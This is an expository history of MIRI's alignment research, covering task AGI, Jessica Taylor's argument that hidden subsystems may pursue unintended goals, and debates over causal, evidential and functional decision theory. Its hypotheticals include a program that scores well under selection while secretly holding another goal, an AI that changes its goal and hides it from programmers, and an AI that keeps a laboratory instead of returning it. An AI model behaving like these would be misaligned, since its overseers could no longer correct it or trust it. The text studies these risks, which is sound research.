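One reader asked whether developers could keep a system small instead of solving a safety problem they expected to appear only at a larger scale. Bensinger thought that a project relying heavily on this would be in very bad shape. He was more hopeful about a system that would not search for solutions its operators did not want than about one that searched for them and failed for lack of hardware. A weak computer is therefore not enough to make a system limited in the sense MIRI wanted; somebody also has to know what the system is searching for.

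Issa Rice, an independent researcher, asked when MIRI would publish the further explanation promised in the 2017 appeal. Bensinger answered that some of the topics were sensitive, and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to write something it felt comfortable publishing. Rice then complained that the plan seemed to have gone from one step (build a Sovereign) to two (build a task AGI, then a Sovereign) and perhaps to three (build a minimal aligned AGI, then a task AGI, then a Sovereign). MIRI had not explained why there should be three steps, or even why it had moved from one to two.

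The third step is probably a misreading. "Task-directed" describes what the system is for, and "minimal" describes how capable it should be, so both can apply to the same machine. Bensinger later described the middle of the list as using a limited task AGI to keep humanity from destroying itself. The complaint about the earlier change is fairer, although MIRI's staff eventually gave a reason for it. Bensinger argued in 2022 that nobody could realistically get CEV running within a few months or years of discovering how to build AGI, and that somebody else might destroy the world if it took longer.

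Whether a task AGI would be easier to build than an autonomous agent is still open to dispute. One critic suspected that it could be harder, because an agent's goals may have a fairly short mathematical description, while "without undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity. Yudkowsky replied that people have no known utility function for an AI to copy, and he considered CEV far more difficult.

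None of this explains why a minimal system would need a theory of logical uncertainty. The 2017 list says that developers must understand their system and that MIRI was looking for "holes and anomalies" in the general understanding of reasoning and decision-making. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, had connected these two points in an account she wrote that January.

### Taylor's five steps

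Taylor's account grew out of conversations with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the University of Oxford. Taylor distinguishes two kinds of reasoning in an AI. Top-level reasoning is reasoning the system does in a way its designers understand, for example by running a well-understood algorithm. The top level produces subsystem reasoning, and by default the designers do not understand how that works.

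AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers understand how it searches through possible moves, plays against itself and adjusts its neural networks. They know less about what happens inside the policy network, which suggests promising moves and may contain something like a prediction of where each move leads.

AlphaGo's search and training method explain most of its performance. The same might not be true of Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method. Its top level is simple, since it just favours the hypotheses that predict best. But the hypotheses are programs, and some of them simulate whole worlds containing intelligent beings who can plan. Taylor expected these planners to dominate the predictions if the method had enough computing power. Whoever set up the method would then be relying on reasoning they had not designed and could not follow.

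Taylor's argument concerns consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their results. People are good at it compared with the AI systems of 2017. They can carry out plans that take years, and they can pursue things such as skills and money because these will be useful later. The argument has five steps:

1. The first AI able to perform a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
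2. If AI develops in the default way, this reasoning will not be at the top level.
3. It will therefore be in the subsystems.
4. A subsystem that reasons this way will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match what people want.
5. The first AI able to perform a pivotal act will therefore pursue the wrong goal and cause a catastrophe.

Research on agent foundations was meant to make the second step false. If researchers understood good reasoning, they could build it into the top level, where they could see it. Taylor noted that they would still have to direct that reasoning towards the right objective, so the theory would solve only part of the alignment problem.

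The argument would apply even to a machine that never changes its own code, so it does not depend on the older worry about errors building up over many self-modifications.

### Whether a pivotal act needs general reasoning

Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the first step. AlphaGo reasons about consequences only on the Go board and does not model the physical world. Cotton-Barratt thought that the first systems able to perform pivotal acts would probably also reason only within certain domains, and suggested studying how wide those domains had to be. Limiting a system in this way would not remove the danger, because some domains are general enough for a misbehaving system to do great harm.

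The nanomachine example can support either view. A system could be superb at the narrow problem of predicting how a molecule will fold without knowing that people exist. But a plan to release nanomachines that melt every GPU has to account for the whole world, including people who might try to stop it. The argument's first step is true of this act only if the AI has to do both the prediction and the planning.

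Taylor considered leaving the second job to people, who would do the general planning and use AI systems as tools. The main drawback is that this might take a lot of human labour and produce worse plans than a superintelligent AI could make. Taylor thought the option might still work if general reasoning turned out not to matter much for the tasks people care about, including pivotal acts, or if the nations and companies involved agreed not to use the more efficient systems.

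Arbital users already disagreed about how much human labour a task AGI would need. In the discussion under the site's article on task AGI, Paul Christiano objected that people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. Each decision might require advice from other AI systems, which would need people to make decisions for them too. If each decision led to three more, one decision would become 243 after five rounds. Yudkowsky did not think a task AGI would be at a computational disadvantage to a Sovereign.

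Christiano's objection is strongest for an AI that people use for everything over many years. A pivotal act is one project, and its operators could plan much of it before switching the AI on. But if Yudkowsky's forecast was right, they would have little time before AGI spread too widely, and a safe method that took three years would be useless.

Another participant pointed out that people and their AI tools would together form a system that plans, since somebody has to pick the pivotal act out of all possible actions. The people would provide the goal, so a random goal would be less likely. But the rest of the argument could still apply if the tools did part of the planning in ways the people could not follow.

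### Hidden reasoning and its goals

For the second step, Taylor's main evidence was that nobody had a theory of good reasoning, even in principle. For instance, researchers were still confused about logical uncertainty and seemed unlikely to resolve this without deliberate effort, because theory usually lags behind practice.

But Taylor also gave a counterexample. The rules of Go determine who will win from any position if both sides play perfectly, so a player who is unsure of the winner has logical uncertainty. AlphaGo's search deals with this by examining a sample of possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. Its designers did not need a general theory of logical uncertainty to write or understand the search. Taylor thought it conceivable that later algorithms would handle more of the problem in the same way. Soares and others at MIRI had a strong intuition that they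 would not, but Taylor was "somewhat confused" about the details of their reasons. Cotton-Barratt could imagine either outcome.

A researcher who commented on the argument accepted its second step, and was confident that subsystems would become smarter than the top level because AI systems would learn how to learn. But the researcher expected them to do this through "a pile of hacks" with no simple and complete description. If a capable machine works this way, a theory of ideal reasoning may not help anyone understand it.

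Cotton-Barratt accepted the third step because it follows from the first two, partly by definition, since Taylor defines top-level reasoning as reasoning that the designers understand. Researchers could therefore also escape the conclusion by learning to understand the networks they had trained. Taylor listed neural network transparency as one of the useful topics for anyone who hoped the top level would stay dominant.

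Cotton-Barratt had conflicting intuitions about the fourth step. Training rewards a subsystem for doing its job, which should often push its goal towards something reasonable, but the Solomonoff example had surprised Cotton-Barratt and made this seem less certain. Another participant doubted that training constrains goals much, because a planner with almost any goal has similar reasons to gain resources and keep existing.

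Another of Taylor's examples shows how this could happen. Suppose a system breeds programs to play video games by keeping and combining those that score highest. One program's goal is a high score. Another has an unrelated goal and has worked out that only high scorers survive. They play equally well, so selecting by score cannot separate them. But the second program must be far more sophisticated, because it has to understand that a selection process exists and plan around it, which a program that represents only the game cannot do. The fourth step is therefore much more plausible for subsystems that can reason broadly about the world than for narrow ones.

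Cotton-Barratt thought that the catastrophe in the fifth step was quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful, but less likely if they were modestly powerful. Another participant answered that any system capable of a pivotal act must be extremely powerful. Cotton-Barratt replied that acts that stabilize the world might become possible before acts that destroy it. There might also never be a single system capable of a pivotal act, only a collection that could perform one together. If those systems all had different wrong goals, it was unclear that catastrophe had to follow.

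This matters especially for a minimal system, because its builders would aim for just enough power to stabilize the world. If that much power is well below what it would take to destroy the world, they have some room for mistakes. But the usual example leaves little room, since self-replicating machines that can reach every GPU on Earth could presumably reach every person too.

Someone who thinks that steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being right, given the steps before them, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance of being right. That is too low to call the theory a requirement, but high enough to justify contingency research if the possible result is human extinction.

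### Understanding for alignment, not for capability

Taylor's first version of the argument suggested that good consequentialist reasoning had a small core that would be important for making AI capable. Soares corrected this version. He thought good reasoning was simple, in the sense that a short program could express it, but he did not expect anyone to need to understand it to build a powerful system. He expected people who understood it to be better at designing AGI in which the important reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

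Soares said that he would be noticeably less worried if developers needed this theory to build a dangerous AI, because they would then have to learn much of what they needed to align it first. But he expected there to be ways to get reasoning capable enough to give an AI a decisive advantage over everyone else without such understanding, and systems built in those ways would be much harder to align.

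Taylor asked whether the simple core must at least appear somewhere inside any highly capable system, even if its designers did not know about it. Soares found this fairly plausible for the kinds of AGI that people could design, but he was not very confident of it, and his argument did not depend on it. He was claiming that designers needed the theory, whether or not the machine would embody it.

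This claim is compatible with the existence of powerful AI whose builders have no theory of reasoning. It would be undermined if the builders of such a system could align it anyway. Christiano was working on ways to do that, and he disagreed with Soares about how hard it would be. In the October 2016 question session, Soares named this disagreement as one of the central reasons the two worked on different projects.

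In its 2017 strategic background, MIRI demanded more than Soares did. It wrote that developers "need to be able to give a reasonable account" of how the system uses all of its AGI-grade computation, much as a security expert can explain simply why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. Developers must also be able to state and check every basic assumption behind that account, and must allow only changes that keep the system understandable. A minimal system would be easier to explain because it would be smaller, but MIRI held it to the same standard.

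A team could know exactly what ideal reasoning looks like and still fail to meet this standard because it couldn't say what a large neural network is doing. The theory helps most if it leads to a different way of building AI, and if a leading project finds that this works well enough to choose it over the usual methods. MIRI's step about steering the field covers both conditions. If neither holds, designers might still use the theory as a guide to what to look for inside a network, which is a smaller benefit.

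MIRI was also preparing in case the field did not change course. In their August 2016 slides, Taylor and colleagues assumed that AGI might come soon and might closely resemble existing machine learning, which is the default path in Taylor's second step. By giving half its research time to that possibility, MIRI treated alignment on the default path as worth attempting even without a finished theory.

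### What a limited design was expected to avoid

Taylor was unsure how a task AGI fitted into the argument, but expected it to reduce some of the dangers. Its designers might need to know less about good reasoning, since they could perhaps avoid some of the problems in decision theory. Its subsystems might also be "small" enough not to develop good consequentialist reasoning independently.

Small subsystems would help with the fourth step, because a subsystem that models only molecules cannot make plans about the wider world. But if the first step is right, the theory is still needed. If a pivotal act takes good general reasoning and the subsystems are too small to provide it, the top level or people must provide it. If the top level does, the designers must understand good reasoning well enough to build it there. A task AGI avoids the need for the theory only if its task requires no general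 reasoning or its operators can do that reasoning themselves.

Keeping the subsystems small may also be difficult. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI* that an AGI has no separate, handmade modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes. It gets both abilities from a more general design, so its builders can't just make one module weaker than the other. They need a good picture of the AI's inner processes to know which limits are easy to impose. Yudkowsky also described an ideal of "taskishness", in which an AI tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization. An AI with a limited overall task does not meet this ideal if one of its parts searches without limit.

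Yudkowsky expected a task AGI to make some other work unnecessary. He told Christiano that its operators would decide which short-term goals lead to good long-term results, so the AI would not have to forecast results a million years away. For example, an AI that makes a burrito with few side effects, and reports any large ones it expects, does not have to know whether burrito-making by AI is good for society. He thought building such an AI might be much easier than getting one to predict people's judgements in full, though still not easy.

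Reflective stability and safely identifying the intended goal stayed on the list of problems for a task AGI, partly because of the method Yudkowsky recommended. He advised people to think about Sovereigns first, write down every problem they found, and only then check which ones became easier for a task AGI. He worried that people who started with the limited system would drop problems too early. This method makes people less likely to overlook a danger, but a problem's presence on the list is then only weak evidence that a limited system has it, so each problem still has to be checked.

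Arbital's article on Vingean reflection gives one reason to keep reflective stability on the list of problems, which is that an agent may want to think differently from how it does now. According to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a system built from known algorithms that does not improve itself would have a much simpler version of this problem, but it might still build outside tools to think in the way it preferred, as people built calculators.

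Taylor's five steps, if accepted, give a reason to study good reasoning in general, but not yet a reason to study MIRI's particular problems. Taylor acknowledged this, saying that nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory and the other topics were the right way to approach the subject. Researchers might instead think about how to train systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. Taylor said the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on "intuitions that are (currently) hard to explicitly argue for".

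The argument supports work on logical uncertainty well, because that problem arises for any system that plans, even a limited one. It gives less support to the theory of self-rewriting agents, although a top level that creates subsystems it cannot predict has a similar problem of trust. By December 2017, MIRI had made "subsystem alignment" one of four main areas of its agent foundations work, aiming to limit how new goal-seeking processes arise inside an AI. Decision theory has the weakest support, since Taylor used it as an example both of a topic that was hard to justify and of one that a task AGI might partly avoid.

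## 2009–2018: Decision theory and whether a limited system could avoid it

Taylor conceded that a task AGI might avoid some of the problems in decision theory. The competing theories give the same answer for most ordinary choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Their answers differ when something else in the world predicts the agent or reasons the way it does, so a system that never dealt with such things could work adequately with any of them.

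### What each theory holds fixed

An agent choosing between two actions has to imagine taking each one, although it will take only one. Decision theories differ over what else should change in the imagined world.

- **Causal decision theory** changes the physical act and whatever the act would cause. Everything else stays fixed, including the past. According to Arbital's *Causal decision theories*, this was the dominant theory among academics as of 2016.
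- **Evidential decision theory** holds fixed only what the agent already knows. The agent asks what it would expect the world to be like if it learned that it had taken the action. Anything correlated with the action can therefore change, whether or not the action causes it.
- **Functional decision theory** treats the agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function and changes the function's output. Anything that computes the same function, or accurately predicts its output, changes too. Other things stay fixed unless the action causes them to change.

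*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains the last idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and one can easily imagine either one being green instead.

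The theory grew out of the "updateless" decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and Yudkowsky's "timeless" version. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* advises an agent to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what the agent will do. Before going away, she put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

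On average, people who take one box and people who take both receive:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential and functional agents take one box, while a causal agent takes both. The causal agent reasons that the closed box is full with some probability p, which nothing it does now can change. Taking one box is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

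Causal theorists know that two-boxers usually end up poorer, but still think two-boxing is the right choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, states a principle behind this view: nobody should choose an act that they know would leave them worse off than some identifiable alternative. One-boxing violates this principle because taking both boxes would always yield $1,000 more. On this view, the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and a rational person can't be blamed for finding an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reason.

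Evidential decision theory does well here but badly in other cases. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and may send a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or it has termites and the homeowner will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because learning that it had paid would prove that the house had no termites. But paying cannot remove termites, and causal and functional agents both refuse.

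### A decision rule that does not endorse itself

Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday to take one box will cause the predictor to fill that box. By the agent's own standards, the rewrite is worth $990,000 and staying as it is would be worth $11,000, so it rewrites itself. If its first chance to do so comes on Wednesday, it sees no reason to. Causal decision theory is therefore not reflectively stable, since an agent that follows it and expects to meet predictors will choose to stop following it.

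Causal theorists can accept this. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that people who can commit themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But after such a commitment, a person only carries out a plan and no longer decides anything, so the commitment does not show that one-boxing would be the right decision later. This reply may well be correct about rationality, but it is less reassuring to builders, who would test an AI that uses one decision rule and later find it using another.

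Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an AI using causal decision theory would repair only part of its decision rule without help. The agent values a rewrite only for what it will cause. If it rewrites itself on Monday, it therefore adopts a rule that takes one box in Newcomb's problem only when the rewrite can influence the prediction. If the predictor works from a copy of the agent's code that she made the week before, the rewrite cannot influence her, and the new rule still takes both boxes.

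Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who has its original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will release it only if sure that the AI will pay. The AI could install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. But it reasons that the researcher's forecast is based on the old code, so the patch cannot change it. If the virus arrives anyway, refusing will cost $50 million more than paying. An AI that was certain of the attack would even pay $49 million to avoid installing the patch. The researcher can work this out from the original code, and so releases the virus.

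The agent never fixes this remaining flaw because it sees nothing to fix. The case is also more plausible than it sounds, since developers normally keep copies of an AI's earlier versions, and someone might steal one.

A functional agent installs the patch because it expects the researcher's model of the old code to reach the same decision it does. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that, as far as they knew, functional decision theory was reflectively stable in "fair" problems. They meant problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the result depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand.

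### Philosophers' objections

Functional agents are stable because they keep to a good policy even after it has failed them. Suppose a blackmailer will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, and makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. If the prediction is wrong with probability e, agents who refuse lose e × $1,000,000 on average, and agents who pay lose $1,000. A functional agent therefore refuses whenever e is below 0.1%. It refuses even after receiving the threat, when it knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that refusing will cost $1,000,000.

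*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) called advice like this "insane". Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, argued that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should obviously pay. Avoiding blackmail is no longer an option for that person, even though people who refuse to pay are blackmailed less often. Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

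The philosopher William MacAskill gave a starker case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who erred once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that they would choose the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box despite the bomb. MacAskill thought that when people are certain of the result of every option, any acceptable theory must recommend the best one.

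Abram Demski of MIRI replied in the discussion that one should judge a policy by its expected outcome before anyone knows which case will arise. People who would take the left box even with a bomb in it almost never find one there, so they save the $100 that people who would take the right box almost always pay. By that measure, taking the left box is the better policy unless avoiding the fire is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski added that a decision problem should always include a definite account of how agents come to be in it. This makes the advice consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a person looking at a bomb should care only about what happens next.

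Other objections concern whether the theory gives definite advice. A functional agent has to imagine its own decision function producing an output that it does not produce, which is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling 3,159. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption, so Schwarz pointed out that if the agent reasons this way, two-boxing would imply that the closed box is empty, that it holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that they had no satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible assumptions. They considered the gap technical, because mathematicians can think sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

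It is also unclear which predictions a functional agent should treat as more than correlations with its choice. In one of MacAskill's examples, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She is not running anybody's decision function, so a functional agent should apparently treat her forecast as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill also doubted that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every positive answer. It could be computing something different, or it could be doing the same sums and using the minus sign to mean "positive", as people in its country do.

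Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for functional decision theory was that agents who use it get more of what they want. Schwarz and MacAskill both replied that this depends on the environment, since somebody might punish people for using the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had excluded such cases as unfair, but they also said they could not yet define fairness precisely.

Schwarz's alternative is useful to an engineer because an agent's values can produce much of the behavior that Yudkowsky and Soares get from its decision theory. Suppose two identical prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. A causal agent that cares equally about both prisoners' sentences has no reason to confess. If the other is silent, silence brings the total to two years instead of ten, and if the other confesses, the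 total is ten either way. Similarly, a causal agent with enough pride would rather suffer the threatened damage than pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone.

MacAskill similarly proposed judging acts and characters separately. Betraying a copy might be the best act on one occasion, although it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. MacAskill expected the right decision procedure to program into an AI to be far messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the AI's circumstances and computing power.

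*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented a version of the theory in a leading philosophy journal, along with new counterexamples to its rivals. But the disagreement continued, and a July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, described the debate as at an impasse.

### Where a powerful system might need the right theory

Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to face these problems often, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Outsiders also have a reason to threaten an AI that controls something valuable if they can tell that it gives in to threats.

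Bargaining raises a similar difficulty. An agent that accepts any offer better than nothing will get very little from partners who know this. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* lists whether to turn down a lowball offer among such problems.

However, replacing causal decision theory does not settle how to bargain. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A person who knows that the other player is an AI with perfect foresight can write 9. An AI using one of the formal versions of updateless decision theory foresees this and writes 1, so its better foresight leaves it worse off.

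Copies of an AI may also fail to work together. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Agents who follow causal decision theory will stay at home if they expect the others to, while agents who follow functional decision theory recognise that they all reason alike, and vote. An AI project might well run thousands of copies of one system. But copies that all want the same task done have no reason to betray one another, and their operators can tell each of them what to do. Operators may also not want copies to cooperate too readily if one copy's job is to report another's mistakes.

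The predictors a limited system is most likely to meet are its own operators. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know an AI's inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Suppose they will let it use a laboratory only if they expect it to give the laboratory back. An agent using causal decision theory would keep the laboratory if that helped it do its job, so the operators would never let it in. Close supervision therefore exposes even a limited system to these problems. A better decision theory would address this only indirectly, because the operators need an AI that is willing to give back the laboratory even if they predicted badly, which is a matter of corrigibility.

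Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes how an AI could expose itself to blackmail by thinking about a remote superintelligence in enough detail. If the AI models a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips, it might conclude that this being will do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goal to making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. A sufficiently detailed model of an alien civilization might also contain conscious beings whom the AI could harm.

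### Ways to avoid the question

One way to avoid the problem is to give the AI a task on which the theories agree. Yudkowsky and Soares show that all three choose the same action when the action causes everything correlated with it. An AI that only designs nanomachines does not need functional decision theory, because the molecules it arranges do not predict its behavior. Governments and rival projects may try to predict an AI that plans the nanomachines' release, so people would have to do that planning themselves, an option Taylor had considered.

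Arbital recommends a similar restriction on thinking about distant superintelligences. No known task requires this of an AI other than a Sovereign, so designers should try to build the first AI so that it does not think about aliens at all. This replaces an unsolved problem in decision theory with the problem of controlling what an AI thinks about. That may be easier, but the designers would need to recognise such thoughts in a system whose reasoning they might not be able to follow.

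A commenter on Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* imagined that nobody had discovered functional decision theory, and that builders made an AI that used causal and evidential decision theory and deferred to people whenever the two disagreed. The commenter asked whether this AI would count as minimal but aligned. The cases already described give a partial answer, as does one in which a driver will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if she predicts that the hitchhiker will pay her $1,000 once safely in town.

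| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Would the AI ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one | Take one | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Betray | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Yes |
| Hitchhiker, once in town | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | No |
| Blackmail by a good predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse | No |
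| Bomb in the left box | Take the right box | Take the right box | Take the left box | No |

The AI would ask about cases where its two theories differ, but not about cases where they agree and functional decision theory gives a different answer. Whether this is a defect depends on who is right about functional decision theory. MacAskill would be content for the AI not to ask about the bomb. The blackmail case is more worrying, because an AI that pays without asking invites further threats.

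The AI's builders could fix this without a new theory by having the AI refer every threat and bargain to its operators. A blackmailer would then have to predict the operators, who can adopt a policy of never giving in. This works if the AI can recognise a threat and has time to ask. Those conditions are plausible for one supervised project, but much less plausible for a Sovereign that acts alone for centuries.

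Soares and Fallenstein discussed a more ambitious kind of deference, in which the AI works out which decision theory people would have chosen given more time. They warned that people would first have to trust the AI to make that choice well, and that current decision theory might not be enough even for this. Causal decision theory also leaves questions open, such as how to identify "the agent's action" when the agent is a collection of transistors that may overheat while it thinks.

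### What MIRI said it wanted from decision theory

In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), Bensinger wrote that MIRI studied decision theory because puzzles about imagined actions, predictors and coordination revealed gaps in the general understanding of good reasoning, not to make sure that AGI systems were "decision-theoretic". Bensinger compared an AGI developer to someone who builds a machine for reasoning about probabilities without knowing probability theory. Such a builder might succeed by trial and error, as evolution did with humans, but would be "flying blind", unable to say in advance which designs were promising or to find the root cause of a fault.

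Bensinger also relayed Soares's explanation, which starts with a function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the world would be if the AI took it. Building the AI means finding actions that score highly, which is a problem of logical uncertainty because nobody can compute the function exactly. Decision theory is needed to choose the right function. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the function from causal decision theory scores taking both boxes $1,000 above taking one, while the function from functional decision theory scores it $979,000 below.

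A puzzle that Demski and Garrabrant describe shows that the gap in understanding does not depend on blackmailers or aliens. An agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
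2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's proof system can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Nobody would build a task AGI this way, and ordinary programs avoid this failure because they compare actions without first proving which one they will take. But the example shows that an obvious way to formalize "choose the action with the best result" can fail on a trivial choice. An AI with a modest task also has to choose between actions, so restricting the task does not remove the reason to study the puzzle.

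Bensinger's statement supports the view that designers need the theory, but not the view that the AI must follow functional decision theory. MIRI had not always limited itself to the first view. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein called the study of decision theory "necessary" for alignment. They argued in part that builders must ensure that an AI compares its actions in a satisfactory way, which is a requirement on the system. They concluded, much as Bensinger did, that the aim was to understand the problem before trusting any practical method.

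Even as a claim about designers, Bensinger's version is weaker than the claim that theory is necessary. Bensinger wrote that understanding gravity makes it vastly easier to build a rocket, but allowed that trial and error can work without theory. Rocket engineers can lose a few rockets while they learn. The builders of a task AGI could likewise fail at small tasks while they learn, but they would get only one attempt at a pivotal act.

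## 2016–2022: Critics question the link to real systems

If designers need a theory of good reasoning before they can trust a powerful AI, other AI experts should be able to see how the theory would help. In 2016, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy asked a group of experts about this while deciding how much to give MIRI. Its staff had talked with MIRI for years and still found MIRI's work unusually hard to evaluate.

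### Five results and twelve reviewers

At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty: "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", an unfinished draft on "optimal predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published. The fifth, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

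Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. MIRI had asked that logical induction stay confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying how MIRI's agenda related to AI safety.

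The outside reviewers judged how new each result was, how long a graduate student would need to match it, and whether it clarified what it means to reason well without being able to deduce everything. The advisers had to judge whether the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI had in mind was real, how much the paper helped to overcome it, and whether other research would help more.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper gets the best reception in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They worked in HOL, a formal logic whose proofs computers can check. Their software proves what a program needs to trust a proof checker much like its own, which trusts another, and so on for any chosen number of levels. Each extra level needs a slightly stronger mathematical assumption. A program could use this to approve a new version of itself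 that would approve the next. The outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, but pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

Both advisers who read the paper doubted that the obstacle was real. One expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it was useful. Even for an AI that did rely on proofs, this adviser thought it would be easier to add enough axioms at the start for any finite number of successors. Soares answered that finite methods help "in a sense" but do not address the underlying problem, because the best models of abstract reasoning still cannot handle reasoning about themselves. The adviser's point is strong for a limited system, since a machine that will build at most a dozen successors needs only a dozen levels of trust. Soares's answer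 gives a reason to study the puzzle, but it does not show that such a machine would fail without a general solution.

The other two papers received worse reviews. One outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought that a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the proofs, and MIRI later published clarifications. That reviewer also considered it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power, since the original question arises from having too little.

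The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that a reasoner can miss some patterns and still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty well. The adviser added that a reasoner can meet the paper's standard while being certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake after more thought. The adviser preferred to study real systems. AlphaGo, for example, should rate a position as winning if it can move from there to one where it has a winning strategy, and researchers can measure how closely its estimates follow this rule as the system grows. The adviser also cited Q-learning, a common way to train an AI to estimate the value of its actions. Q-learning systematically overestimates these values, and researchers had recently reduced the bias with a modified version called double Q-learning. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but thought other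 machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared all the work they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

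MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Soares had given a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call "Inductive Coherence" good and a 60% chance of "meh". The reviewers' reaction is therefore weak evidence about how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers' view of deep learning is a separate matter. It rests on what kind of AI they expected, and an elegant proof would not have changed it.

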